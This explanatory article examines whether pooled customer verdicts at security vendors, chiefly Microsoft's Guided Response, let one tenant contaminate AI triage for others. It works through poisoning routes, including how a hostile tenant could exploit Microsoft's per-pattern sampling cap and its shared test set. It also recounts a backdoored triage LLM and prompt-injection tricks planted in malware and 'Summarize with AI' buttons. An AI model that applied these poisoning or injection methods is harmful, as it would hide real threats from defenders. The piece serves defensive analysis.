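# When security vendors pool customers' verdicts: can one customer contaminate detection for all?

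## What is pooled security feedback, and what would contaminate it?

Pooled security feedback is threat information that a security vendor collects from many customers and uses to improve its service for all of them. For example, an analyst at one company marks an alert as a false alarm, another company submits a suspicious file, and the vendor adjusts its detection rules, or the AI model that advises analysts, for everyone. Vendors value pooling because each company sees only a small share of the attacks in circulation. But if one customer's input can change what other customers see, a careless customer can make detection worse for them, and an attacker with a customer account may be able to do so deliberately.

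The feedback typically starts in endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches computers for signs of attack, or in extended detection and response (XDR), which also watches email, identity and cloud systems. The vendor usually runs the service in its own cloud, where each customer has a separate account and data space called a tenant. Microsoft has published an unusual amount about its XDR product, Defender, so its internal workings are the easiest to follow.

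### From an alert to a verdict

Suppose an engineering firm's IT contractor connects to an employee's laptop one evening with a remote-control program. The laptop's EDR software records an unfamiliar program taking commands from an address outside the firm. This triggers an alert from a detector, which *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Gharib and colleagues, 2024) defines as a rule or machine-learning model that generates alerts. If a second alert concerns the same laptop, the XDR service combines the two into one incident.

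The incident then goes to the firm's security operations centre (SOC) for triage, the first sorting of alerts into those that need action and those that the team can close. Triage is hurried work. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, cite internal Microsoft measurements in which an organisation can see up to 232 incidents a day, 51% of which nobody ever resolves. In this case the analyst searches the tenant's records, rings the contractor, hears that the visit was genuine and closes the incident, which involves choosing a verdict.

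Analysts use three grades, whose names vary across Microsoft products. The last column follows the advice Saban (2022), then at Microsoft, gave Defender customers in *Reduce time to response with classification*.

| Grade | What it means | Label in Defender | Label in Sentinel, Microsoft's incident-management product | Does the customer want such alerts in future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | The alert is right and the threat is real | True positive | True Positive – suspicious activity | Yes |
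| Benign positive | The alert is right but the activity is harmless | Informational, expected activity | Benign Positive – suspicious but expected | Yes, in case a real attacker causes the next one |
| False positive | The alert is wrong | False positive | False Positive – incorrect alert logic, or incorrect data | No |

The contractor's visit is a benign positive. A fourth outcome, the false negative, is a real threat that the service fails to flag. It has no row in the table because there is no alert to grade. Customers have to report it by another route. Microsoft lets them submit missed or wrongly detected items, such as emails, attachments and web addresses, for analysis.

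Everything before the analyst picks a grade happens inside the firm's tenant. The grade helps the firm keep its queue in order, but it may also reach Microsoft. Saban called classification a "feedback channel for Microsoft", and Microsoft tells customers in its current guidance that classifying incidents helps tune Defender's detection over time.

Feedback counts as pooled only if it influences results for other tenants. Microsoft's Guided Response, which suggests grades for new incidents, trains on the grades that customers' analysts have given. Freitas and Gharib, by contrast, collected 1,088 customer grades from 208 organisations over 120 days to measure how often a new threat-detection agent was right. They list feeding such grades back into the agent's investigations as future research. The grades they collected left the tenant, but Freitas and Gharib give no sign that these changed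 what any other customer saw.

Some of the verdicts a vendor collects come from its own analysts rather than from customers. *How Microsoft Defender Experts uses AI to cut through the noise* (Goel, 2025) describes a managed service in which Microsoft's analysts investigate incidents for customers. Software compares each new incident with hundreds of thousands of these past investigations and grades it if the match is strong enough. Analysts check any incident graded as noise. A hostile customer could not write these verdicts, but it could stage the events that the analysts judge, which would take more work and give it less influence.

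Other systems learn from verdicts without pooling them. ANCHOR, the investigation system in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), adds analyst-confirmed attacks to a store of high-risk rules and adds false alarms to its profile of normal behaviour. Both are kept for a single deployment, so a wrong verdict hurts only the organisation that gave it.

### Two directions of contamination

Contamination happens when a wrong input from one tenant, whether accidental or deliberate, changes results for other tenants. Deliberate contamination is called poisoning. A wrong verdict that affects only the tenant that submitted it is not contamination, and neither is a correct verdict that changes everyone's results, since that is how the service is meant to work.

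Contaminated feedback can hide a real threat. Suppose a criminal group holds an account with an EDR vendor, runs its new password-stealing program on its own computers and marks every resulting alert as a false positive. If the vendor's shared model gives those verdicts enough weight, a hospital that later encounters the same program may receive no alert, or an alert with a recommendation to close it. The first outcome is a false negative, and the second works like one.

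Contamination can also make harmless software look malicious. Suppose a company sells bookkeeping software, and a rival with an account at the security vendor reports that software as malware. If the vendor accepts the report, accountants across its customer base will find their bookkeeping program blocked by a false positive.

Contamination that blocks legitimate software is easier to correct than contamination that hides a threat. Accountants who cannot open their books complain within the hour, and their own analysts grade the alerts as wrong, which pushes the shared result back towards the truth. A suppressed alert produces no complaint and leaves analysts nothing to grade. Contamination that hides a threat is therefore more worrying, because it also removes much of the feedback that might have exposed it.

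An experiment in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) suggests what a model contaminated in this way might look like. In its scenario, a security team replaces its alert-triage model with a fine-tuned version, meaning one with additional training on selected examples, because the new version scores better on a security benchmark. Somebody has biased that version to dismiss alerts containing a particular string, in this case those about a user called Alice. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* calls this kind of attack targeted because it produces outputs of the attacker's choosing, whereas a non-targeted attack makes the model worse overall. An attacker with one threat to hide would presumably prefer a targeted attack, since a model that got worse at everything would be easier to catch in testing. The scenario supports the claim that a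 triage model can have this kind of blind spot, but it takes place inside one organisation and the poison enters through fine-tuning, so it leaves open whether customers' verdicts could have the same effect.

### Mistakes, disagreements and lies

Most wrong verdicts are probably honest mistakes by busy analysts, and the products can apply one mistake to many alerts. Saban explains that a verdict set on an incident applies to every alert in it, and Defender also lets analysts classify a list of similar alerts at once. Sentinel requires analysts to give a reason before closing an incident, although "Undetermined" is one of the options. Labels can also change meaning between products without anybody making a mistake. A customer on the Microsoft Tech Community forum reported in 2022 that incidents closed as benign positives in Sentinel appeared as true positives in Defender for Cloud Apps. The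 customer found this reasonable, since the alert was correct in both cases. But the difference matters when a system learns from the labels, because one describes harmless activity and the other an attack.

Disagreement is harder to deal with, because both customers may be right. An answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and question site, lists typical benign positives: a penetration test (an attack the organisation commissions on itself), activity by an approved application, or an employee raising their own access rights to make a legitimate change. Each of these can look exactly like an intrusion. The engineering firm's contractor and a burglar who installs the same remote-control program on a law firm's laptop may leave the same traces in the EDR record, down to the file and the commands. The difference is whether the firm gave permission, which is recorded in a contract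 or in somebody's memory, where the software cannot observe it.

The engineering firm's verdict is true for the firm but becomes false when a vendor reads it as a verdict on the program. Contamination can happen this way without anyone lying or being careless. The benign-positive grade has a partial safeguard, as Saban's advice to keep expecting such alerts shows, but it works only if everyone uses the grade in the same way. Freitas, Gharib and colleagues found no standard definition of a benign positive and saw inconsistent grading both between and within SOCs. Their data also suggest that a pool receives this grade, the one that depends most on local knowledge, more often than any other: across a sample of 12 regions, customers' analysts had graded 46% of incidents benign positive, 35% false positive and 19% true positive.

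A vendor can't tell from a single verdict whether a customer is lying, mistaken or running a test. When it receives a false-positive verdict on a program that steals passwords, the verdict may come from a tired analyst, a security laboratory deliberately testing the program, or the program's author. A pattern of verdicts might show which, though a patient attacker would try to avoid creating one.

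A vendor that responds to conflicting verdicts in the natural way, by trusting all of them a little less, gives a hostile customer a way to lower its confidence. *PECR* (2026), a specification for ranking software vulnerabilities in corporate networks, analyzes the same problem in its own evidence feeds. Lowering confidence is the right reaction to honest disagreement or missing data, but an adversary can provoke the same reaction to load analysts with extra work. An attacker can also take over a source that everyone trusts and use it to keep submitting plausible falsehoods.

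### Tenant isolation has two meanings

Vendors commonly promise to keep tenants isolated, which can mean that nobody else can read a tenant's data or that nobody else's data can change its results. Research on attacks against machine learning separates the two. A taxonomy of such attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers' goals, in the OECD's summary, by the property they violate, which can be availability, integrity or privacy. Reading another tenant's records breaches privacy, while changing its results breaches integrity, and a system can be strong on one and weak on the other.

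Guided Response has both arrangements. Its search for similar past incidents stays within the customer's own organisation, while its triage model learns from many organisations. Other organisations' verdicts help produce the grades the model suggests to a customer, even though the customer never sees their incidents. The opposite combination exists in industry groups whose members read one another's threat reports but decide privately what to do about them. A vendor's assurance that customer data never crosses tenant boundaries may therefore be entirely accurate without ruling out contamination.

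Some attacks on AI assistants resemble contamination without involving a pool. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) relays the security company ESET's finding that a malicious script carried a comment asking about nuclear weapons, apparently so that an AI model examining it would refuse to continue. Public reporting has not identified a product that the trick defeated. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) describes a marketing version of the idea. Microsoft found 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant instructions in assistants' memories so that the assistants would later favour those companies. Neither attack needs one customer's verdict to reach another customer, because the malware acts on whichever assistant reads the file and the planted memory acts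 on the user who clicked.

### What kinds of evidence exist

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that grades techniques by where they have worked. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack) or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. The poisoned triage model that ignores Alice belongs at the feasible end.

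Two related cases concern samples in shared detection systems, but neither involves a customer's verdicts influencing a security assistant. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and see how antivirus products classify them. Somebody had used a code-altering tool to turn one ransomware file into many variants, and some that could not run still received the same ransomware label. The other case is an allegation, which the company denied, that the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky tricked rivals into flagging harmless files.

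Searches of news, the web and research papers up to late 2026 found no publicly confirmed case of one tenant poisoning a security assistant for other tenants. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody appears to be tracking how often it happens. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, reports no incidence figure for data poisoning of any kind in the analyst and survey sources checked for it. An affected customer would also see only an ordinary missed detection, which is common, and only the vendor has the records that could connect it to another customer's verdicts.

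## How does one customer's verdict reach other customers?

One customer's verdict can affect other customers by at least five routes. The customer may submit a file that the vendor then judges for everyone, or grade alerts that later help train a shared model. The vendor may present the customer's handling of an alert as advice to others with similar alerts. If the customer reports a phishing email, this may lead to copies being removed from other companies' mailboxes. If it buys a managed service, the vendor's analysts may turn events on its computers into training examples.

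The risk of contamination depends mostly on who makes the final decision. When a customer submits a file, the vendor decides. But when a service looks up how other customers handled similar alerts, an analyst may see those customers' own decisions. SentinelOne sells such a service and has published little about any check on those decisions before analysts see them.

### Submitting a file to the vendor

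Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, runs a file-analysis service called WildFire. When a customer's firewall does not recognise a file, it forwards the file to WildFire, which runs it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and records its behaviour. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Verdicts*, WildFire then classifies the file as malicious, phishing, benign or grayware (obtrusive software, such as adware, that poses no direct threat). If the file is malicious, WildFire also generates a signature, a pattern that firewalls use to recognise and block it, and Palo Alto Networks makes the signature available to firewalls worldwide.

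A customer's analysts don't have to do anything for a file to be submitted, so the submitter need not be a customer. A criminal who emails a file to a WildFire subscriber has in effect submitted it. The vendor's analysis still produces the verdict, so if the file behaves innocently in the sandbox and gets a benign verdict, the criminal has fooled the vendor without using any customer's judgement.

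Palo Alto Networks runs separate WildFire clouds for different regions. Each analyses samples independently, but the company shares their verdicts globally. Firewalls can fetch a signature as soon as WildFire generates it, according to the company's *WildFire Real-Time Signature Updates*. In an undated marketing datasheet, *WildFire*, the company claimed that a discovery at any of about 26,000 subscribers could protect all of them in as little as five minutes. A wrong verdict would presumably spread just as fast.

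A customer's opinion enters the process when they dispute a verdict. Under the steps in Palo Alto Networks' *WildFire report incorrect verdict virus false positive or false negative*, the customer opens the file's report in the WildFire portal, proposes a different verdict and gives a short reason. The company reviews the request manually before replying. If the dispute concerns a signature, Palo Alto Networks also asks the customer to check that few antivirus products on VirusTotal flag any of the files tied to it. This check makes it harder for one customer to succeed with a false claim, though it helps less if several antivirus companies have made the same mistake.

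A signature made for one file can accidentally match a harmless one, which the company calls a signature collision. The affected customer can exempt the harmless file on its own firewalls. If the collision is likely to affect other customers, the company asks the customer to tell its support staff, who may disable the signature for everyone.

A customer who wants to change the shared verdict has to persuade someone at the vendor. A customer with its own on-premises WildFire appliance can change a verdict there without asking. But according to Palo Alto Networks' *Submit a Sample Verdict Change (API)*, that change applies only to samples submitted to the appliance, and the same file keeps its old verdict in the global cloud. Similarly, Microsoft Defender customers can submit items with their opinion for Microsoft to judge, while any allow or block entry a customer adds to its own list applies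 only to its own tenant.

A vendor can still make mistakes when it controls the verdicts. Pingoru's *Incorrect Verdicts Issued in WildFire* (2026), a third-party copy of a Palo Alto Networks status notice, reports that WildFire gave a set of files the wrong verdict on 25 February 2026. The company had corrected all of them by 1 p.m. Pacific time the next day, so some wrong verdicts may have remained in place for more than a day. The notice gives no cause, and nothing in it suggests that a customer's submission was responsible.

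### Grades that train a shared model

The grade an analyst picks when closing an incident spreads more slowly. In a system like Microsoft's Guided Response, the engineering firm's verdict on its contractor could become one training example among a great many. The firm's analyst may not be thinking of other companies when entering it. The verdict can affect them only after the vendor trains and releases a new version of the model, and then it changes only a suggestion, which their analysts can reject.

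Vendor staff are unlikely to check each grade, because checking means repeating the triage. CrowdStrike (2025), an EDR vendor, assumed five minutes per alert when it calculated how much time its AI product saves. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), also from CrowdStrike, puts the figure at about an hour. The paper describes a model trained on 388,336 graded detections. Re-examining all of them would take roughly 32,000 working hours even at five minutes each.

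Errors in training data are also harder to undo than errors in a file verdict. Palo Alto Networks could correct its file verdicts one by one, but a vendor that finds a false grade in its training data generally has to retrain the model without it, and may not know how much that grade affected the model.

### Grades from the vendor's own analysts

A vendor can rely less on customers' verdicts by training on those of its own staff. CrowdStrike runs a managed service, Falcon Complete, whose analysts investigate alerts for customers. CrowdStrike (2025) said in announcing a triage feature for its AI assistant, Charlotte AI, that it had trained the assistant on millions of triage decisions, which it described as years of "curated" decisions from Falcon Complete. Charlotte AI rates each new endpoint detection as a true or false positive and recommends what to do. It also closes low-risk alerts without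 waiting for a person, within limits the customer sets.

As with Microsoft's managed service, a hostile customer can influence these grades but cannot write them itself. To grade the alert on the engineering firm's laptop, the vendor's analyst would probably have to ask the firm whether it had hired a contractor. If the firm lied, a grade based on that lie would enter the training data as a trusted expert's judgment.

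CrowdStrike advertised that Charlotte AI triages with over 98% accuracy. A footnote defines accuracy as the share of its decisions that match those of Falcon Complete's analysts. This is a reasonable measure of how well the product imitates the analysts, but it can't reveal their mistakes, because a decision that repeats a mistake counts as accurate.

The paper by Khanna and colleagues describes in more detail how such a model behaves. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* presents the paper as work on a Charlotte AI classifier. The labels came from a large SOC at a cybersecurity company that the paper does not name. The model sorts Windows detections into malicious or benign, with no separate label for benign positives. An authorised contractor's visit and a false alarm therefore presumably get the same label, which loses the local knowledge that distinguished them.

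A second model estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and the system can act on the most confident answers without human review. The SOC's analysts said they would be comfortable closing alerts automatically if 98% of those the system confidently called benign were benign. The researchers set the confidence threshold to meet that target on two weeks of data, but on the following week's detections only 90.8% were benign. About one in eleven automatically closed alerts would have been malicious, instead of one in fifty.

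A simpler model that answered without reasoning first held up better on that measure, at 98.3%, but it was confident about far fewer alerts. It would have closed 21.8% of the benign ones, compared with 64.8% for the reasoning model. No attacker was involved. Khanna and colleagues attribute the drop on that measure to changes in the data and recommend monitoring and regular recalibration. Anyone looking for hostile influence on such a model would have to distinguish it from shifts of this size.

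Past verdicts may also reach the model without training. In one example from the paper, an alert warned that PowerPoint might be part of a code-injection attack, and the model judged it benign. It did so partly because the activity was common, both locally and globally, and partly because two statistics attached to the alert, "precision" and "threatpct", were zero. These appear to record how often earlier alerts of the same type had turned out to be real. If so, a verdict on one alert could affect how the model judges the next alert of that type as soon as the statistics update.

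### Looking up what other customers decided

In 2024 SentinelOne, another EDR vendor, introduced a feature based on that idea, called Global Alert Similarity, as part of its AI assistant, Purple AI. Techzine's *SentinelOne promotes Purple AI from security assistant to autonomous SOC analyst* described it as a score that compares results from customers worldwide, where a high score means that other customers also regard the finding as dangerous. Later that year, *SentinelOne Autonomous Cybersecurity Announcements* (McDowell, 2024), an industry analyst's note, described automatic triage that used insights from thousands of anonymised alerts.

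The 2025 version made the connection between customers more visible. According to SentinelOne's product announcement, *Agentic Cyber Defense Defined*, analysts can see how other customers and SentinelOne's own experts have handled similar alerts. The assistant also estimates how likely an alert is to be a true positive. SentinelOne's current product page, *Purple AI*, calls the feature Community Verdict and says that SentinelOne trained it on investigations by Wayfinder, its managed service, and that its "global analyst community" continuously refines it. Community Verdict therefore seems to combine the vendor's expert grades with customers' decisions.

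All of this is marketing or coverage of product launches. In these descriptions, SentinelOne does not explain what makes two alerts similar, how many customers must agree before their view counts, or whether its staff check a customer's decision before it affects what other customers see. SentinelOne promises on the same product page that customer data never trains its models, but a service can look up past decisions without training on them.

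Honest verdicts could mislead the law firm. The engineering firm and several like it may have dismissed alerts about their contractors' remote-control program. If so, the law firm's analyst will find that most other companies dismissed alerts similar to the one about the burglar's copy. An attacker could try to produce the same result deliberately by dismissing alerts that no honest customer would dismiss.

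The comparison helps an attacker less when the program is new. Purple AI also assesses whether an alert is common or novel, and an alert with no close match has no past dismissals to reassure the analyst. To benefit from the pool, an attacker would first need similar alerts to exist, and those would give the vendor an early look at the program.

A look-up can respond faster than a model that needs retraining because, in principle, a verdict could take effect as soon as an analyst saves it. SentinelOne has not published how often the comparison updates, though Techzine reported SentinelOne's technology chief, Ric Smith, as saying that the model behind the automation learns continuously.

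Customers can let verdicts trigger automatic responses or have them prompt an analyst, the trade news site SecurityBrief reported in June 2026. SentinelOne states in its *Purple AI* datasheet of March 2026 that responses run only within policies the customer has approved in advance, or with explicit authorisation. Pooling can influence the response too. McDowell noted that SentinelOne's automation tool suggests workflows to analysts using "peer-driven insights". If a customer adopts a suggested workflow and lets it run automatically, other customers' habits can influence what happens on its computers.

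### Removing email on other customers' word

Email security has a more forceful version of the same idea. KnowBe4, known for training employees to spot phishing, sells PhishER, which sorts the suspicious emails employees report. The PhishER Plus version adds a global blocklist, which stops mail matching threats reported at other customers, and a global quarantine, which removes matching messages already in a customer's mailboxes. KnowBe4 says in its marketing that the shared data has been checked by trained users, a machine-learning model and its own researchers. If that description is accurate, an employee's report starts the process but is not enough on its own to get an email blocked or removed at other customers.

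IRONSCALES, another email-security company, markets a community of customers' security teams whose decisions help its AI assistant, Themis, judge newly reported emails. Customers can let Themis resolve reports by itself. A shared "safe" verdict could therefore affect other customers, as a shared "malicious" one could. A blocklist or quarantine, by contrast, acts only on mail judged malicious, so an attacker who contaminated it could block legitimate messages but could not directly make a phishing email look safe.

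Wrongly removed mail may also take longer to correct than wrongly blocked software, which users notice at once. If a supplier's invoice is removed from a mailbox overnight, the recipient may never learn that it arrived, and the supplier may assume that the recipient is slow to pay.

### Feedback meant for one organisation

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent also learns from analysts' corrections, but Microsoft designed the learning to fit one organisation. The agent began as the Phishing Triage Agent and still takes feedback only on email alerts. When an employee reports an email, the agent decides whether it is a real threat. It closes false alarms as false positives without asking anyone and leaves real threats open for an analyst. In most organisations, more than 90% of reported emails are harmless, according to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's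 Defender blog, so the agent closes most of the reports it examines.

An analyst who disagrees with the agent's classification can change it and explain why. Microsoft stores the explanation for audit, but the agent uses it only if the analyst also selects an option to teach the agent. The agent turns the explanation into a lesson, which the analyst can preview, and the software checks that the lesson is relevant and does not conflict with earlier ones. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent uses it as supporting evidence for similar emails. An administrator can reject a lesson later, and removing the agent deletes all its feedback.

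The lessons would make little sense at other organisations. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent learns that document-sharing emails should come only from a single approved provider, which would be wrong at any company that uses a different one. When the agent had an earlier name, Microsoft presented the feature as a way to adapt the agent to how an organisation interprets phishing.

All of this suggests that the lessons stay in the tenant, but Microsoft's documentation for the agent contains no explicit statement that they do, so a customer who needs certainty would have to ask. Even if the written lesson stays in the tenant, the correction may still contribute to the shared service, because the analyst corrects the agent by changing the alert's classification, which is also feedback that helps Microsoft tune Defender. The agent's documentation does not address this.

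The table compares the five routes with the single-organisation agent. "Not published" means that the vendor material discussed above does not answer the question.

| Route | What goes in, and from whom | Vendor staff review | When it takes effect | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File submission (WildFire) | Unknown files, which firewalls forward automatically; disputes from customers | Manual for disputes; a sandbox judges new files | Minutes for new malware, by the vendor's claim; after review for disputes | Firewalls block the file, or stop blocking it |
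| Training on customers' grades (Guided Response) | Grades from customers' analysts | Unlikely for each grade | When the vendor releases a newly trained model | Suggests a grade |
| Training on managed-service grades (Charlotte AI) | Grades from the vendor's analysts | Vendor staff write the grades | When the vendor releases a newly trained model | Suggests a grade; closes alerts if the customer allows it |
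| Look-up of similar alerts (Community Verdict) | Decisions by customers' analysts and the vendor's experts | Not published | Not published; possibly at once | Advises analysts; triggers responses if the customer's policies allow it |
| Crowdsourced email removal (PhishER Plus) | Emails reported by customers' employees | Yes, by the vendor's claim | Once the vendor accepts the threat | Blocks or removes matching emails |
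| One organisation's agent (Security Alert Triage Agent) | Lessons that the organisation's own analysts choose to save | None described; the organisation's administrators can reject lessons | When the analyst saves the lesson | None intended |

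## How does a triage model trained on many customers' verdicts work?

Microsoft has described Guided Response in enough detail to trace how one customer's verdict reaches the advice that other customers receive. The system has been part of Copilot for Security, Microsoft's AI assistant for analysts, since April 2024. It suggests grades, finds similar past incidents, and recommends containment steps. Microsoft retrains the model that suggests grades every week. In 2025 Microsoft added a second source of pooled advice, a threat-intelligence graph called TITAN.

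### How a verdict becomes training data

Suppose the engineering firm's analyst closes the incident about the contractor's visit as a benign positive. At the next weekly run, Microsoft's software gathers recent alerts from the organisations in the firm's region, along with any grades their analysts gave. It describes each alert with 67 numerical measurements and five categories: the organisation, detector, product, alert type and severity.

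Freitas, Gharib and colleagues include the organisation's identity so that the model can learn the habits of individual SOCs. Each organisation and each detector gets its own column in the data. Some regions have up to 50,000 organisations and more than 100,000 detectors, which is too many columns to process. The software therefore puts organisations with fewer than ten alerts under one generic label, which makes very small customers indistinguishable from one another. It groups detectors in the same way.

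The software then groups the alerts into incidents and drops those that nobody graded. If the alerts in one incident have different grades, the incident takes the most common one, and a tie counts as a true positive. This is a sensible precaution, but it only settles disagreements within one customer's incident, because customers never grade each other's incidents.

The software then limits repetition by keeping at most 1,000 randomly chosen incidents for each combination of pattern and grade. An incident's pattern is the list of detectors that raised its alerts, so incidents at two companies share a pattern if the same detectors fired. Freitas, Gharib and colleagues introduced this cap to save memory and do not present it as a security measure.

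That still leaves tens of thousands of columns. Principal component analysis, a standard compression technique, replaces them with about 40 blended columns that keep 95% of the variation in the data.

The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree puts an incident through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the forest combines the trees' answers. The software trains forests on 70% of the graded incidents, uses 10% to choose the best settings and holds back 20% for testing. It then compares the new model's scores with those of earlier models. The new model only has to come within a few percentage points of them, because new detectors and products make the scores fluctuate.

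Every 15 minutes, the current model grades new and updated incidents. Customers see a suggestion only if the model's confidence is high enough that about nine in ten such suggestions should be right. Microsoft runs a separate copy of the system in each geographic region to comply with privacy rules, so the engineering firm's verdict can affect the suggestions shown to a law firm in the same region but not to one elsewhere.

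### How often the suggestions are right

Across 12 sampled regions, the triage models averaged a macro-F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines precision (what share of the incidents given a grade deserve it) with recall (what share of the incidents that deserve a grade receive it), and macro-F1 weights the three grades equally. With the confidence threshold, the models make a suggestion for 41% of incidents.

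For one region, Freitas, Gharib and colleagues also published a full count of right and wrong answers on the test set:

| Grade from the customer's analyst | Model: true positive | Model: benign positive | Model: false positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 | 1,149 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 | 4,855 |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 | 3,156 |

They describe mistaking a real threat for something harmless as rare, at 2.4%. That figure is the 220 missed threats divided by all 9,160 incidents, most of which were not threats. The model missed 19% of the 1,149 real threats.

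These results come from the setting that maximises F1, before the confidence threshold removes doubtful suggestions, so customers should see fewer such mistakes. But the test treated customers' grades as the correct answers, so if an analyst closed a real attack as a false positive and the model agreed, it counted as a success.

### What would limit a hostile customer's grades?

Freitas, Gharib and colleagues don't discuss poisoning in their paper or its appendix. This is not unusual. *REFINE* (2026), which describes a triage system that learns from analysts' decisions within one company, explicitly assumes that nobody has manipulated the labels. Apparently nobody has published a test of how false grades affect Guided Response, so their effect can only be inferred from its design.

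Take the criminal group that marks alerts about its own password-stealing program as false positives. The cap would stop it from adding more than 1,000 false-positive grades for any one pattern. How much 1,000 grades matter depends on the region:

| Region in the paper | Incidents in two weeks | Graded incidents available to the model | Share that 1,000 grades would make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (fewest incidents) | 10,000 | 8,900 | 11% |
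| 2 | 4.7 million | 46,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 (most incidents) | 5.1 million | 49,000 | 2.0% |
| 8 (most graded incidents) | 657,000 | 139,000 | 0.7% |

A region with more incidents is not necessarily safer. Region 1 had nearly eight times as many incidents as region 8 but contributed about a third as many graded incidents, partly because its many organisations and detectors took up memory.

The cap applies to each pattern separately, so one customer could fill all 1,000 places for one pattern and then do the same for another. A cap per customer would address this, but the published design doesn't include one.

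The cap could give false grades more influence, because it applies to each grade separately. Suppose honest customers have graded 10,000 incidents of a common pattern as true positives, and a hostile customer has graded 1,000 as false positives. After the cap, the model trains on 1,000 of each, so the share of false grades for that pattern rises from 9% to 50%. The model could still use its other measurements to tell the two groups apart, but its training data would no longer reflect that honest grades outnumbered false ones by ten to one.

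A hostile customer would probably struggle to make a random forest worse overall. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that flipping 5% to 20% of the labels in collections of small images reduced a random forest's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Other experiments found larger effects. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found that accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of labels flipped, and *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) also found larger losses with more flips. All three papers measured average accuracy, but the criminal group only needs the model to overlook one program.

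For that purpose, the group's share of grades for similar incidents matters more than its share of the whole pool. Microsoft's trees can be up to 100 levels deep and can keep splitting the data until a subset contains fewer than 5 to 15 incidents, depending on the settings. A few dozen consistent grades might therefore decide the answer for a new program that no honest customer has graded. The hospital's incident would still have to resemble the ones the group staged on its own computers, and a real break-in often triggers other alerts too, which would weaken the resemblance.

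Recording each organisation's identity could help limit the damage, since the model could learn that one odd account grades everything as a false positive. This probably works poorly for small accounts. An account with fewer than ten alerts has no column of its own, and other small accounts' columns are likely to be lost in the compression to 40 columns, which favours variation that affects many incidents.

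The confidence threshold offers better protection. If false and honest grades conflict, the model should be less confident, and the hospital would then get no suggestion instead of a wrong one. Its analyst would have to judge the alert without a suggestion, as already happens with 59% of incidents.

The comparison with earlier models is a weak check against a targeted attack. If the model in the results above had dismissed another 100 real threats as false positives, it would have missed 28% of threats instead of 19%, but its macro-F1 would have fallen only from 0.91 to 0.89. Microsoft may tolerate a drop that small.

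The test set has another weakness, because it comes from the same pool as the training data. About a fifth of the hostile grades would end up in it, and a model that had learned them would score higher for repeating them. If Microsoft also uses customers' grades to set the confidence threshold, as seems likely, false grades could make the model look more reliable at that step too.

A contaminated model could also affect the search for similar incidents, even though that search uses only the customer's own history, according to Microsoft's current documentation. The search goes back up to 180 days and looks first for incidents with the same pattern and the same suggested grade, which comes from the shared model. If the model wrongly suggested "false positive" to the hospital, the search would start with incidents that had received the same suggestion, and the hospital's own history might then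 seem to confirm the mistake.

The model that recommends containment steps has no such cap, and in the smallest region it was trained on only 270 examples. A customer who had taken 100 of those actions would have supplied more than a third of the examples. But this model only chooses between containing an account, isolating a device and stopping a virtual machine. False examples could lead it to recommend the wrong response, but not to classify an attack as harmless.

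### Whose judgement is in the pool?

Microsoft released some of this data publicly as GUIDE, a set of about 1 million graded incidents from 6,100 organisations over two weeks. Outsiders can use it to check how much one organisation's grades reveal about another's.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, examined the training portion of GUIDE, which contains 707,108 incidents from 5,340 organisations. They measured the uncertainty of an incident's grade in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The grade had 1.50 bits of uncertainty, and knowing which organisation the incident came from removed 1.03 of them, or about two thirds. Several large organisations gave every incident the same grade.

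An organisation's past grades for alerts from the same detector correctly predicted its later grades 91% of the time. Across organisations, the simple indicators Liu and Wang tried did no better than always guessing the most common grade. They concluded that the grades reflect each organisation's policy, and paused the study they had planned to run on GUIDE.

This is mildly reassuring about contamination. If grades mostly record local habits, a model that takes the organisation's identity as an input can learn to give other organisations' verdicts less weight. Customers with little history of their own would benefit least, because the model has few of their grades to learn from. However, Liu and Wang used only ten indicators based on alert metadata. Microsoft's model uses many more measurements, so it may learn more across organisations than theirs could.

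Local habits would also make a hostile account harder to spot. Several large, presumably honest organisations always give the same grade, so an account that marked everything as a false positive would look less suspicious. An account that gave an unusually large number of grades would not stand out much either, since the ten most active of the 208 organisations supplied 23% of the customer grades that Freitas and Gharib collected for their threat-detection agent.

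GUIDE is also becoming outdated. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, call it a snapshot from an earlier set of products and detectors, and say live queues have since become more varied and noisier.

### What TITAN added

The weekly model learns to grade whole incidents, while TITAN scores the things that appear in them, such as files, internet addresses and email senders, from 0 (benign) to 1 (malicious). TITAN updates every hour, according to *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024).

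TITAN's starting scores draw partly on customers' verdicts. The published inputs include how many organisations have graded something a true positive, how many alerts about it customers graded true positive, and how many they graded false or benign positive. They don't include how many organisations graded it harmless. One customer adds at most one to a count of organisations but could add many to a count of alerts. Microsoft keeps the weights of these inputs secret, but depending on what they are, a single tenant may find it easier to make something look harmless than malicious.

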